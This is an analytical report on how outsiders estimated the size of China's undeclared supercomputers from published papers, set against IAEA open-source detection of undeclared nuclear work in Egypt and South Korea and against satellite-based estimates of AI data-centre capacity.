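In January 2026 another paper, *Matrix-PIC* (Rao, Cui and colleagues, 2026), described adapting a plasma simulation to a "domestic" computer with the LX2 chip. One of its authors was Yutong Lu, who directs the supercomputing centres in both Shenzhen and Guangzhou, according to Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking*. Readers who recognised the name could have guessed that a national centre was getting a new machine. They would probably have placed it in Guangzhou rather than Shenzhen, about 100 kilometres away, where LineShine is, because all the authors gave addresses in Guangzhou and had run one of their tests on Tianhe Xingyi, the Guangzhou centre's machine.

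A related paper from April, *POLAR-PIC* (2026), still calls the computer the "LS pilot system" but gives more of the missing numbers. It puts "over 256" cores in each processor and the clock rate "at or above 1.3 GHz". With 128 operations per core in each cycle, these figures give at least 42.6 teraflops per processor. The real chip has 304 cores at 1.55 gigahertz and a peak of 60.3 teraflops, so treating the lower limits as exact would have given an estimate 29 per cent too low. Someone may have told the scientists to keep the specification vague. The pilot could also have used an earlier, slower version of the chip.

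The first known paper to reveal the machine's size was online by 17 April. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training an AI model that predicts the forces between atoms. It names LineShine, describes 20,480 nodes as the full machine, and gives the peak of each processor as 60.3 teraflops. With two processors per node, that makes 2.47 exaflops. Lu was again an author, as were three people who had worked on the flame paper. They wrote it as a Gordon Bell entry, with a "justification for prize", so outsiders again got the facts they needed because researchers were competing for the prize.

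The Shenzhen centre announced the machine a week later, on 24 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *China announces CPU-only exascale supercomputer with 47,000 homemade processors*. The centre promised more than 2 exaflops of sustained performance from 47,000 processors in 92 cabinets. The official listing followed on 23 June.

| Date | Source | Nodes | FP64 peak a reader could calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
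| August 2025 | The flame paper | 256 (pilot) | None |
| April 2026 | *POLAR-PIC* | – | At least 42.6 teraflops per processor |
| By 17 April 2026 | Zhou and colleagues | 20,480 | 2.47 exaflops |
| 24 April 2026 | Shenzhen centre's announcement | about 23,500 | 2.83 exaflops, at 60.3 teraflops per processor |
| 23 June 2026 | TOP500 | 22,680 | 2.74 exaflops |

### What the press made of it

News reports that spring were less accurate than the papers. They described LineShine as a future project, although Zhou and colleagues had already used more than 20,000 of its nodes. Tom's Hardware wrote that the project "would pack" 47,000 processors into its cabinets, and Mujtaba, in *China's LineShine Supercomputer To Hit 2 ExaFlops With 47,000 CPUs*, guessed that it would start operating around 2029 or 2030.

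In May, TechNode (2026) reported a performance of up to 1.54 exaflops and "more than 2.45 million CPU cores". But the article's 40,960 processors, at 304 cores each, would have 12.45 million cores, so someone had apparently dropped the first digit. TechRadar's *China unveils a CPU-only supercomputer capable of 1.54 exaflops* repeated the wrong core count but explained that 1.54 exaflops was a speed reached in AI training. A reader who mistook it for the FP64 peak would have put that peak at little more than half its real value.

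### Checking the official figures

The TOP500 entry gives 13,789,440 cores, 304 cores per processor and a clock rate of 1.55 gigahertz. Lockwood supplies the number of operations per cycle, 128 for each core. The rest is arithmetic:

- 13,789,440 cores ÷ 304 = 45,360 processors
- 45,360 processors ÷ 2 = 22,680 nodes
- 304 cores × 128 operations × 1.55 billion cycles per second = 60.31 teraflops per processor
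- 45,360 processors × 60.31 teraflops = 2.736 exaflops

The result matches the official peak, so outsiders use the same calculation for OceanLight that an owner uses for the Top500. The calculation also helps catch mistakes. A table in Dongarra's report gives LineShine 13,698,720 cores, which must be a misprint because it is not a multiple of 304.

Zhou and colleagues' estimate was 10 per cent below the official peak, entirely because their count left out 2,200 nodes. It would also have given a decent forecast of the Linpack score. Fugaku's Linpack score was about 81 per cent of its peak, and applying that ratio to the estimate gives 2.0 exaflops, compared with LineShine's actual score of 2.198.

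No known paper from before the listing gives the power consumption, which TOP500 puts at 42.2 megawatts. The closest earlier figure came from a conference talk in 2026, which ServeTheHome reports gave 690 watts per processor, or 31 megawatts for all 45,360. Estimating the total from that figure would still have meant guessing the power used by memory, networking and other components, which is about a quarter of the total.

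Even the official entry probably leaves out part of the machine. Lockwood, who calls the full size "a bit mysterious", inferred 23,552 nodes from a network diagram that Lu showed in Hamburg. The April announcement's 92 cabinets of 256 nodes give the same total. The complete machine would then have a peak of 2.84 exaflops, and the Linpack run would have left 872 nodes unused. *CerebroSim* (2026), a September paper on brain simulation, describes LineShine as having 22,680 nodes, but that number may come from the list, where it covers only the nodes used in the Linpack run.

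Scientists called 20,480 LineShine nodes the full machine when the real total was 11 to 15 per cent higher, which is a reason to treat OceanLight's node count as a minimum. A similar gap would raise OceanLight's peak from about 1.5 exaflops to 1.7 or a little more. The gap for OceanLight is probably smaller, because teams have published runs on it for years and several give 1.5 exaflops for the whole system, while LineShine was still new in April 2026.

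### How much warning the flame paper gave

The flame paper revealed the processor about ten months before the listing and eight months before the announcement, but the project was already well under way. Hardware development had begun in 2023, and no known paper mentioned the chip in the first two years. Installation may also have begun by the time the paper appeared, since TOP500 gives 2025 as the installation year.

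The paper gave almost no indication of how large the full system would be. The pilot had 1.1 per cent of the nodes later used in the Linpack run and a peak of 31 petaflops, about the same as the first phase of Tianhe Xingyi. The word "pilot" implied that a larger system would follow, but that system could have been ten or a thousand times larger.

Earlier Chinese prototypes would have offered a rough guide to LineShine's node count. OceanLight has about 210 times as many nodes as its 512-node prototype, and Tianhe-3 has at least 107 times as many as the 1,024-node MT-3000 prototype. Scaling up the LS pilot by the same ratios gives 27,000 to 54,000 nodes, somewhat more than LineShine has. But two precedents are too few for a reliable forecast, and converting the node count into exaflops would also have required knowing the chip's speed.

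The best early clue to LineShine's size and location came in 2021, before the flame paper, when Kahaner described plans for a two-exaflops machine in Shenzhen. The planned machine had a different processor from another supplier. The flame paper named no site, so readers had no particular reason to connect it with those plans.

No known article from 2025 reported on the LX2. In November 2025, three months after the paper appeared, The Next Platform still listed China's national laboratories among the owners who boycott the Top500. Its detailed account of the machine, *A Deep Dive On China's "LineShine" All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer* (Morgan, 2026), came out two days after the official listing. Tadashi Ogawa, whose online thread Lockwood recommends for "authoritative references", seems to have followed the evidence most closely. Mujtaba credits Ogawa for the April news, but there is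 no sign that Ogawa or anyone else had noticed the pilot system the previous summer.

### Who made the chip

The TOP500 entry lists the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center as the computer's manufacturer. It doesn't identify who designed the LX2 or which factory made it, and Dongarra writes that the fabrication process is "not stated".

Many reports credit Huawei with the chip. ITPro traces one such report to Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm that called the chip "Huawei's LX2", and notes that the Shenzhen company has not disclosed the developers. Lockwood found Huawei's mathematical library and communication software on the machine. This is weak evidence about the hardware, because a centre can run Huawei's software on an Arm processor that another company designed. For the Linpack run, TOP500 lists versions of the open-source packages OpenBLAS and OpenMPI.

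China Electronics News (2026), relaying the Shenzhen centre's account, calls the LX2 "self-developed" and says it contains the first Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, but does not say who developed the chip or who produces the memory. Without those names, outsiders can hardly estimate how many more LX2 processors China could make, or tell whether other machines already use them.

### Why China declared this machine

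No known official statement explains why China submitted LineShine after withholding OceanLight and Tianhe-3. State media coverage fits the view of the experts who told Reuters that China wanted recognition for its chip design. *China's supercomputer returns to top of global ranking*, a Global Times report (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), quotes Chinese experts who call LineShine a major step in overcoming foreign technological constraints. In November, *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (People's Daily, 2026) made much the same point.

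But OceanLight could have brought the same recognition in 2021, when its reported Linpack score was more than twice that of the leader, Fugaku. The wish for prestige doesn't explain why China waited five years.

A more plausible difference is where the chips came from. If TSMC made OceanLight's processors, as Dongarra guessed, China might have lost its supplier by publicizing the machine. The Shenzhen centre says LineShine contains no foreign-made components, which would leave Washington less to cut off. The silence about the factory also fits this explanation, since a Chinese chipmaker may still depend on foreign equipment and have reason to avoid attention. The explanation remains a guess because nobody has established who made either processor.

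The people in charge in Shenzhen may have wanted to take part in the Top500. Lu has spoken at international conferences for years and presented LineShine in Hamburg. But Lu also directs the Guangzhou centre, whose Top500 record did not include Tianhe Xingyi in 2025, so Lu's preference can't be the whole explanation.

Tom's Hardware calls the submission "a deliberate change of posture", but so far the change seems to apply to one large machine. If China had changed its general policy, it could also have entered the two older machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3. Both were still absent from the November 2026 list. OceanLight's reported 1.05 exaflops would have placed it fourth, between the American machines Frontier and Aurora. LineShine kept first place with the same score as in June, while China as a whole ranked seventh by number of systems, according to Xinhua.

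The April paper also points to another machine that China has not declared. Zhou and colleagues ran their program on a second Chinese supercomputer, which they call CNIS and also describe as exascale. CNIS reached 1.048 exaflops in FP32 on about 45,000 graphics-type processors. This was 35.5 per cent of its peak, so the FP32 peak is about 2.95 exaflops, nearly twice OceanLight's. No Chinese machine except LineShine appears in the top ten of either 2026 list, though an FP32 figure alone does not show whether CNIS would pass one exaflops on Linpack.

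## Scientific papers as evidence of undeclared nuclear work

No outsider has a legal right to ask who owns CNIS or how big it is. Nuclear inspectors have more legal power when a scientific paper describes something a government has not reported. Most countries have a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that requires them to report their nuclear material and lets inspectors check the reports. South Korea's agreement gives the agency "the right and the obligation" to apply safeguards to all nuclear material in the country's peaceful nuclear activities.

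In June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Of these, 144 also had an Additional Protocol, which requires a state to declare more of its nuclear work, including some research that uses no nuclear material, and to give inspectors access to more places.

### How the IAEA reads the literature

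The IAEA built up its collection of open literature after adopting the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. Its staff compile a file on each state for a regular evaluation, usually once a year. *Open Source Information Acquisition, Analysis, and Integration in the IAEA Department of Safeguards* (Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki, 2009) reports that by 2009 they were preparing more than 100 files a year. Software filtered thousands of items a day, and analysts read hundreds of them. The agency also paid for scientific databases, because ordinary search engines covered only a small part of the literature. It used staff who could read languages other than its official ones. *Technical Publications As Indicators For Nuclear Fuel Cycle Declarable Activities* (El Gebaly, Schuler and colleagues, 2014) describes how analysts use papers and patents to work out what technology a state has and who is working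 with whom, and compare the results with the state's declarations. Patents can give an early warning because inventors often file them before publishing anything else.

*AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) says that an IAEA analyst's search still depends on the exact terms that appear in a document. The same weakness delayed the discovery of papers on Tianhe-3's processor, which readers could find only under the name "MT-3000".

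The IAEA gets most of the information it uses from the states themselves, according to its *Information collection and evaluation*. But a state's declaration is unlikely to reveal what it omits, so Pabian, Renda and Cojazzi (2018), in *Open Source Analysis in support to the identification of possible undeclared nuclear activities*, consider open sources potentially the main way to find undeclared work.

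### Egypt

In 2004, IAEA staff examined documents published by current and former officials of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority and found signs of nuclear work that Egypt had never declared. The agency raised the matter with Egyptian officials that September and then made several inspections. Its Director General reported the results to the governing board in February 2005 (GOV/2005/9).

The inquiry uncovered many omissions, which Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Egypt's Reporting Failures 'Matter of Concern'* summarises. Egypt's first declaration, in 1982, left out 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride, a compound used in preparing uranium for enrichment, as well as 3 kilograms of uranium metal and some thorium. Egypt had also imported fuel rods containing enriched uranium and used them in experiments related to separating plutonium.

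Between 1990 and 2003, Egyptian scientists irradiated small amounts of natural uranium in 16 experiments. Irradiation turns some uranium into plutonium, which chemists can separate after dissolving the material. The Egyptians dissolved the irradiated uranium but extracted no plutonium. They had done similar experiments in earlier decades, but officials could not find the records. In 1987 they also tested a pilot plant for separating plutonium and uranium, but they never completed it.

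The two reactors used for the irradiation were already under IAEA safeguards, so inspectors had evidently missed more than a decade of experiments during routine inspections. But the papers may not have revealed everything on the list. The Arms Control Association says they prompted the inquiry but doesn't match them to particular experiments, and Egypt may have volunteered some of the facts once inspectors began asking. The agency also had a separate lead from traces of nuclear material in samples taken from Egyptian hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling radioactive material. It asked Egypt about the traces in 2001, and Egypt replied two years later that the particles came from contaminated reactor water.

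Egypt attributed the omissions to "differing interpretations" of its obligations. The IAEA found no indication of a weapons programme, and its findings up to February 2005 were consistent with Egypt's account.

In its safeguards report for 2008, the IAEA described the issues as "no longer outstanding", but it also said that Egypt had found more unreported material, including depleted uranium, in a nationwide search that began after October 2006. Inspectors had also found particles of highly enriched uranium at the Inshas nuclear site in 2007 and 2008. Egypt thought they might have arrived on contaminated transport containers, but the agency had not identified their source. In *The IAEA Reports on Egypt*, Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, complained that the agency should have told its board about these discoveries sooner, though he saw no grounds for concluding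 that Egypt had deliberately evaded its obligations. Even with Egypt's cooperation, two years of questions and inspections had not uncovered everything.

### South Korea

South Korea's unreported experiments became known in the same year, but publications contributed much less to their discovery. The table draws on the IAEA Director General's report to the board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (GOV/2004/84, 2004).

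| Unreported work | When | How the IAEA learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Enriching uranium with lasers | 2000 | South Korea's declaration of August 2004 |
| Separating plutonium | 1982 | Samples from a reactor site, beginning in 1997 |
| Making uranium metal | 1980s | Partly from inspections in 2004 |
| Enriching uranium chemically | 1979–81 | Open-source information, followed by a question |

The laser experiments caused the most concern. Scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) had used lasers to separate uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, from the heavier uranium-238. They started with 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium and produced 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. Its enrichment averaged about 10 per cent, but some reached 77 per cent. That is theoretically high enough for a weapon, although the quantity was far too small.

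Four years before the experiments, KAERI had already published a good deal about its lasers. Gorwitz (1996) surveyed this literature in *The South Korean Laser Isotope Separation Experience* and found "a very active program". Gorwitz wrote that the program aimed to separate isotopes of rare-earth metals for use in reactors, and that most of the important papers were in Korean and untranslated.

In a survey updated after the disclosure, Gorwitz (2004) pointed out that KAERI scientists had published measurements of uranium vapour since the early 1990s. One paper on uranium dated from 1994, but Gorwitz had not discussed it in the 1996 survey. The papers showed that KAERI had most of the necessary skills and an interest in how uranium absorbs light, but not that anybody had enriched uranium. A specialist who read the literature before 2000 did not conclude that anybody had.

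The IAEA asked to visit KAERI's laser centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. Kerr reports in *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program* that a South Korean official later argued the country had no duty to admit the inspectors because it had not yet ratified its Additional Protocol. The protocol came into force in February 2004. Inspectors visited the centre the following month, but South Korea did not let them take samples and still maintained that its laser enrichment research had used no nuclear material. On 23 August it submitted its first declaration under the protocol and admitted that the research had used nuclear material.

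The IAEA's Director General reported that the agency wanted to confirm what the laser centre was doing, but did not explain what prompted its first request in 2002. Analysts may well have read KAERI's papers, but others had suspected a laser programme long before those papers appeared. According to Kerr, the CIA inferred a "limited" programme in a 1978 assessment from South Korea's purchases of laser equipment, although it had no evidence of uranium experiments. Publications may therefore have contributed to the IAEA's request, but nothing in the public record shows that they prompted it.

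The duty to declare probably did more to reveal the experiments. KAERI did not tell its own ministry about them until June 2004. Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* suggests that KAERI thought it could hide them because they used so little uranium. The new protocol required a fuller declaration, and South Korea had told the inspectors that they could take samples once it had submitted one, so a false declaration would have been risky.

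The Director General's report attributes only one discovery, the chemical enrichment experiment, to open sources. The IAEA asked about it after the main disclosure, and South Korea described it in October 2004. Scientists had used 700 grams of uranium oxide to try to show that they could make reactor fuel with 3 per cent uranium-235. They reached 0.72 per cent, barely above the natural level.

The plutonium inquiry began with two particles that inspectors found in samples from a Seoul reactor site in 1997. The sampling technique was new, so the agency treated the result cautiously. South Korea did not acknowledge plutonium work when the agency first raised the matter in 1999. It admitted the 1982 experiment only in March 2004, after more samples confirmed the first result. The admission came more than six years after inspectors found the particles, whereas Egypt's papers led to a report within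 months.

The board ended its discussion that November. It expressed "serious concern" about the failure to report but noted that the quantities were small and that the experiments did not seem to have continued. The IAEA (2004) statement also cites the case as proof that the Additional Protocol is useful.

### From a lead to a verified finding

A paper that describes undeclared work is a lead, and it becomes a verified finding only after someone has asked the state about it and checked the answer. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) similarly distinguishes monitoring, which raises suspicions, from verification, which investigates them.

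The second stage added a great deal in South Korea, where inspectors made three trips between August and November 2004. They interviewed scientists, examined records, took measurements and samples, and sealed the dismantled equipment. Early results confirmed that the uranium had been laser-enriched to an average of about 10 per cent.

Another sample contradicted what South Korea had told the inspectors. Officials had said that a batch of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate, came from a former coal mine, so it should have been natural uranium. It was actually depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment. Despite their legal rights, the inspectors also could not confirm how much uranium metal South Korea had made, because it had dismantled the laboratories in 1994.

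Outsiders have leads on OceanLight and Tianhe-3 but have never verified them. The April 2026 paper on reactor steel, for example, gives a node count and a peak performance for Tianhe-3 that are inconsistent. An inspector with powers like the IAEA's could ask the operator which number was wrong and then count the cabinets. Without such an inspector, outsiders have to wait for another paper, which may repeat the mistake.

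Analysts of Chinese supercomputers also have no declaration to compare a paper with. The Egyptian documents mattered because they differed from a declaration that Egypt was legally required to keep complete. The Top500 is voluntary, so OceanLight's owners broke none of its rules by staying off the list, and the scientists who published the machine's node count exposed no violation.

The supercomputer papers are better evidence in one respect, because they reveal quantities. The Egyptian papers only had to show that someone had probably handled unreported material, since even small amounts could breach the agreement. The weights in the Director General's report came from the inquiry that followed. Outsiders could calculate OceanLight's peak performance without the operator's help. If states had to declare computers above a certain size, as some proposals for overseeing AI would require, the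 same calculation could show that an undeclared machine was over the limit.

Such an agreement would also have to specify which places inspectors could enter. South Korea had been under safeguards since 1975 but could still keep inspectors out of a government laboratory for more than a year.

### Programmes that the literature did not reveal

Inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programmes before 1991, a failure that Peh and Park say undermined international confidence. Libya's covert bomb programme came to light only in 2003, as Al Arabiya's *IAEA finds high-enriched uranium traces in Egypt* notes. In Iran, inspectors found uranium particles at three undeclared locations and spent years asking for explanations. The IAEA's Director General concluded in 2025 that the sites were part of an organised nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

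None of these accounts credits scientific papers with the discovery. The scientists involved may still have published related work whose significance nobody recognised, as happened with KAERI's uranium measurements. But people working on a secret weapons programme have strong reasons not to publish, and their superiors have even stronger reasons to stop them. The method probably works best on research that its authors regard as ordinary science, such as the Egyptian irradiation experiments or a climate simulation on OceanLight.

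Nobody can calculate how often the method fails, because a programme that published nothing and escaped all other detection would not be counted. Barletta and colleagues warn that "absence of evidence" is not necessarily "evidence of absence". The IAEA therefore combines its reading of scientific papers with inspections, environmental samples and satellite images before it concludes that a state has no undeclared activities.

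A published paper can also be wrong or deliberately false. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, an IAEA symposium paper, includes the scientific literature among the sources that could mislead analysts, and Parada and colleagues warn that AI makes fakes easier to produce. The IAEA can test a doubtful paper by questioning the state and, where its agreements allow, visiting the laboratory. Analysts of Chinese supercomputers can only check whether a paper's numbers agree with each other and with what other teams have published.

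## Machines that leave no papers, and other ways to find them

Outsiders could measure OceanLight and Tianhe-3 because scientists use both machines and publish their results. A computer of the same size used only to break codes or simulate warheads would have produced no prize entries or published node counts. Because of this selection effect, a count based on papers includes only the Chinese supercomputers that do open research, and the total can't be used to infer how many others exist.

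### Secret work and secret machines

A supercomputer can be publicly listed even if its work is secret. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, runs classified simulations for the American nuclear weapons programme, but it is on the Top500, so its score is public. American intelligence agencies disclose much less. In 2021 Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced a ten-year, $2 billion contract to provide high-performance computing to the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. The price gives some idea of the scale, but the company did not say how many processors it would supply.

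NUDT belongs to the military, but its engineers published the design of Tianhe-3's processor. Papers also show only part of what a machine is used for. The known OceanLight papers describe civilian research, but the machine could be used mostly for something else.

There is much less public evidence of a large Chinese machine reserved for secret work. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a military complex in Beijing, probably a hardened command centre, may also house a data centre for a covert AI programme. He found "no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities" but adds that China would try to hide any, so no search could prove the idea wrong. Outsiders know where the complex is but not what it contains, whereas they know OceanLight's processors in detail but still disagree about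 which city it is in.

### The third exascale design

Rival designers built China's three exascale prototypes of 2018. Two of the projects led to OceanLight and Tianhe-3. The third belonged to Sugon, a manufacturer that uses processors from the related firm Hygon. No known paper describes an exascale machine built by Sugon.

Papers do describe a smaller Hygon-based computer, ORISE, one of the four machines in the reactor-steel study by Han and colleagues. It has 7,086 nodes, each with one 32-core Hygon processor and four Hygon accelerators that the team compares to AMD's MI60 graphics chip. ORISE's peak is 200 petaflops, a fifth of an exaflops, so its 28,344 accelerators contribute about 7 teraflops each.

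The lack of papers does not show that Sugon's exascale machine was never built. A cancelled order or a replacement would be evidence that it wasn't, while a tender or a building would be evidence that it was built but no papers about it were published. Without evidence of either kind, we can't tell whether it was built.

There is good evidence that the two-exaflops machine Sugon was to deliver to Shenzhen was not built. The United States blacklisted Sugon in 2019, and Shenzhen has since installed LineShine instead.

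It is not known whether Sugon built an exascale machine anywhere else. Han and colleagues call ORISE "the most advanced GPU-based supercomputer in China", which would rule one out if it were true, but Zhou and colleagues reported their run on the exascale machine CNIS in the same month. CNIS's processors have an FP32 peak of about 66 teraflops each. ORISE's accelerators would reach roughly 14 if, like the MI60, they are twice as fast in FP32 as in FP64. CNIS therefore has much faster chips, and Han and colleagues either had not heard of it or did not count it. If Hygon made the CNIS chips, the machine could be a later form of the Sugon design, but this is a guess.

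*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study published with the research group Epoch AI, has a dataset containing 64,000 "Shensuan-1" chips, Hygon's first accelerator. That is more than twice as many as ORISE has, so the dataset evidently includes other Hygon hardware. Even if all 64,000 were in a single machine, its FP64 peak at ORISE's rate per chip would be only about 0.45 exaflops.

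### What other evidence measures

Several kinds of evidence do not depend on a machine's users publishing anything. Each measures something different.

| Evidence | What it can measure | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Processor design, nodes used, speed | Location, power, machines without published work |
| Satellite images | Site, construction dates, cooling capacity | Type of chip, user, purpose |
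| Power supply | The most hardware a site could run | Efficiency of the hardware, actual use |
| Chip production and imports | Chips available to a country or company | Where the chips are |
| Tenders and permits | Planned purchases, buildings and generators | Whether the plan went ahead |
| Human sources | Plans and unpublished results | Whether the informant is right |

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group identifies AI data centres in satellite images by looking for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Analysts use each cooling unit's type, size and number of fans to estimate how much heat it can remove, then multiply by the number of units. Since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, the result approximates the power available to the computers.

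The model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling for a Google building in Omaha, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook one type of cooling unit for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Figures for a site's electricity supply also need careful interpretation, because the Top500 lists a machine's average power consumption during the benchmark, not its peak demand. Pilz and colleagues found that the peak is typically about 1.5 times as high, so LineShine's 42 megawatts would correspond to a peak of about 63 megawatts.

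Chip production limits how much computing power a whole country or company can have. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that combines customs records with domestic production. Memory supply is another check, because AI chips need high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it available in 2026 as Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer. But the supply of high-bandwidth memory could not have limited estimates of OceanLight, whose nodes use ordinary DDR4 memory. Outsiders also don't know for certain which factory made OceanLight's processors, so they have no production figures for them.

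Permits and purchase notices can give exact numbers, but often for planned equipment. In the United States, an air-quality permit may list every diesel generator planned for a site before any are installed. China's rules differ, but the notice that placed Tianhe-3's processor in Tianjin also described a planned purchase.

Insiders can reveal a project before there is anything to photograph. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of about one gigawatt that may begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. The information came from people familiar with the project, not from DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company behind it. According to TechNode (2026), DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips there, depending on how many Huawei can make. These plans could still fall through, as the 20-exaflops machine predicted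 for 2025 apparently did.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) combines several of these sources to estimate the capacity of a large AI data centre in Inner Mongolia. The estimate is in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

The analysis began with satellite images of three zones containing nearly identical three-storey buildings. It excluded the northern zone, which had too few cooling towers to keep powerful AI chips from overheating. Four buildings in the other zones had dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of computing hardware.

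The next step was to establish which buildings were running. In some images the cooling fans had coloured "ghosts", a sign that the blades were turning. Another image showed what looked like water vapour above a tower. Three buildings appeared to be running. The fourth was finished but idle, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) cites a local government notice about its completion in September.

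Cottier and Bye inferred which chips were inside from Huawei's estimated sales, because no image could show them. They assumed four months between sale and installation, and estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. One 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100, so the 910Cs contribute roughly 80,000 of the final estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents.

The estimate also depends on how full the buildings are. Epoch AI multiplied their capacity by 76 per cent, the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger development zone, so its site record gives only 216 megawatts for the same four buildings once all are running. If Huawei fills more or less of its racks than the zone average, the estimate is wrong by the same proportion.

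The 90 per cent range for Horinger's capacity runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, a factor of almost four, while the uncertainty about OceanLight's peak is a few per cent. But Cottier and Bye could give the site's location and the approximate month each building started up, neither of which is in the OceanLight papers. They could also compare it with Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, which has about 14 times the capacity. Colossus 2 would still be larger if Horinger's true figure were at the top of the range.

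### What OceanLight is worth for AI

An FP64 peak is a poor guide to how well a machine can train AI, because training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. In Pilz and colleagues' comparison of Japan's Fugaku and Microsoft's Eagle, the two machines have similar Linpack scores, at 0.44 and 0.56 exaflops, but Eagle's 8-bit peak is almost seven times as high because its graphics chips have circuits made for low-precision arithmetic.

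Converting OceanLight into H100s raises the same problem. The table uses the 108,960 nodes of the largest known run and Nvidia's data sheet figures for the fastest version of the H100.

| Measure | OceanLight | One H100 | H100s needed to match OceanLight |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 peak | 1.53 exaflops | 67 teraflops | 23,000 |
| FP16 peak | 6.03 exaflops | 989 teraflops | 6,100 |
| Memory bandwidth | 33.5 petabytes per second | 3.35 terabytes per second | 10,000 |

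The FP64 figure overstates OceanLight's value for AI training almost fourfold. Its FP16 peak is 6 exaflops, about 3 per cent of the peak of Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025. The newer Tecorigin, which Han and colleagues also used, has 512 nodes, less than half a per cent as many as OceanLight, but its FP16 peak of 1.31 exaflops is more than a fifth of OceanLight's.

Liu and colleagues call OceanLight's memory "relatively modest", which is true for physical simulations in FP64. For AI, OceanLight is better balanced than an H100, because a node must perform 180 FP16 operations per byte to run at full speed, while an H100 needs about 295. However, it takes about 18 nodes to match one H100, and they must exchange data over a network that is much slower than a chip's own memory. OceanLight would therefore probably train a model more slowly than 6,100 H100s would, although the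 BaGuaLu team showed that it can hold a very large one.

Bandwidth matters more for running a finished model. Pilz and colleagues note that Nvidia's H20 can match the H100 on some of these tasks with a seventh of the computing power. Software also matters, and Epoch AI describes the tools for Chinese AI chips as poorly documented and unstable.

Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether to count OceanLight's processors as AI chips, but included the machine because it was among the ten fastest AI systems of its time. They include only machines with at least 1 per cent of the leading system's performance. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so by late 2026 a new machine would need around 11,000 to qualify, which is more than OceanLight has.

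*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports a national total of 788 exaflops in FP16 by June 2025. OceanLight would account for less than 1 per cent of that.

### How much open sources cover

Pilz and colleagues collected their data from automated web searches, company announcements, the Top500 and published lists. They estimate that the data cover 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of March 2025. They got this figure by comparing the chips in their dataset with estimates of how many chips manufacturers had produced and how many chips large companies owned. They found about 43 per cent of Meta's chips, but 3 per cent of those owned by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and none of Apple's.

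Epoch AI's later catalogue of data centres, which relies more on satellite images, covers an estimated 46 per cent of global AI capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. It is better at finding large sites. Epoch AI warns that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a substantial share of the total. OceanLight, at a reported 35 megawatts, would be among them.

Two Chinese-speaking analysts helped Pilz and colleagues search for machines in China. Official Chinese announcements often left out the type and number of chips, or gave a speed without the number format. Some combined several sites into one total, and others gave only the number of racks. Even so, the dataset covered 10 to 20 per cent of China's FP16 capacity, as estimated by the market research firm IDC, in each year from 2020 to 2024.

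One machine can distort a sample this small. The Chinese systems in the dataset total 18.8 FP16 exaflops for 2021. If that includes OceanLight, which is absent from the Top500, that one computer supplies almost a third of the total. Pilz and colleagues found that China's share of global performance rose to about 40 per cent by early 2022, but were unsure whether the rise was real or due to gaps in their data.

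Tianhe-3 is a worse problem. The dataset lists 160,000 MT-3000 processors, the same number that The Next Platform had worked out from a rumoured speed. It also gives their share of all FP16 performance as 0.0 per cent, presumably because Pilz and colleagues had no FP16 rating for the chip.

None of these coverage figures measures how many secret government machines are missing. IDC and the production estimates mainly track chips that companies sell. A computer that a state builds for itself, with processors that never reach the market, could be missing from both the dataset and the total used to check it.

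### Whether a large secret site would be found

Researchers who design ways to verify international AI agreements also need ways to find undeclared machines, because a state could report only some of its data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes looking for undeclared sites with satellite images, information from suppliers, news reports and social media. It describes images and open sources as especially useful when combined with inspections of suspicious sites, much as the IAEA treats a paper as a lead to follow up. It also proposes that inspectors check buildings against their declared designs, as the IAEA already does at nuclear facilities.

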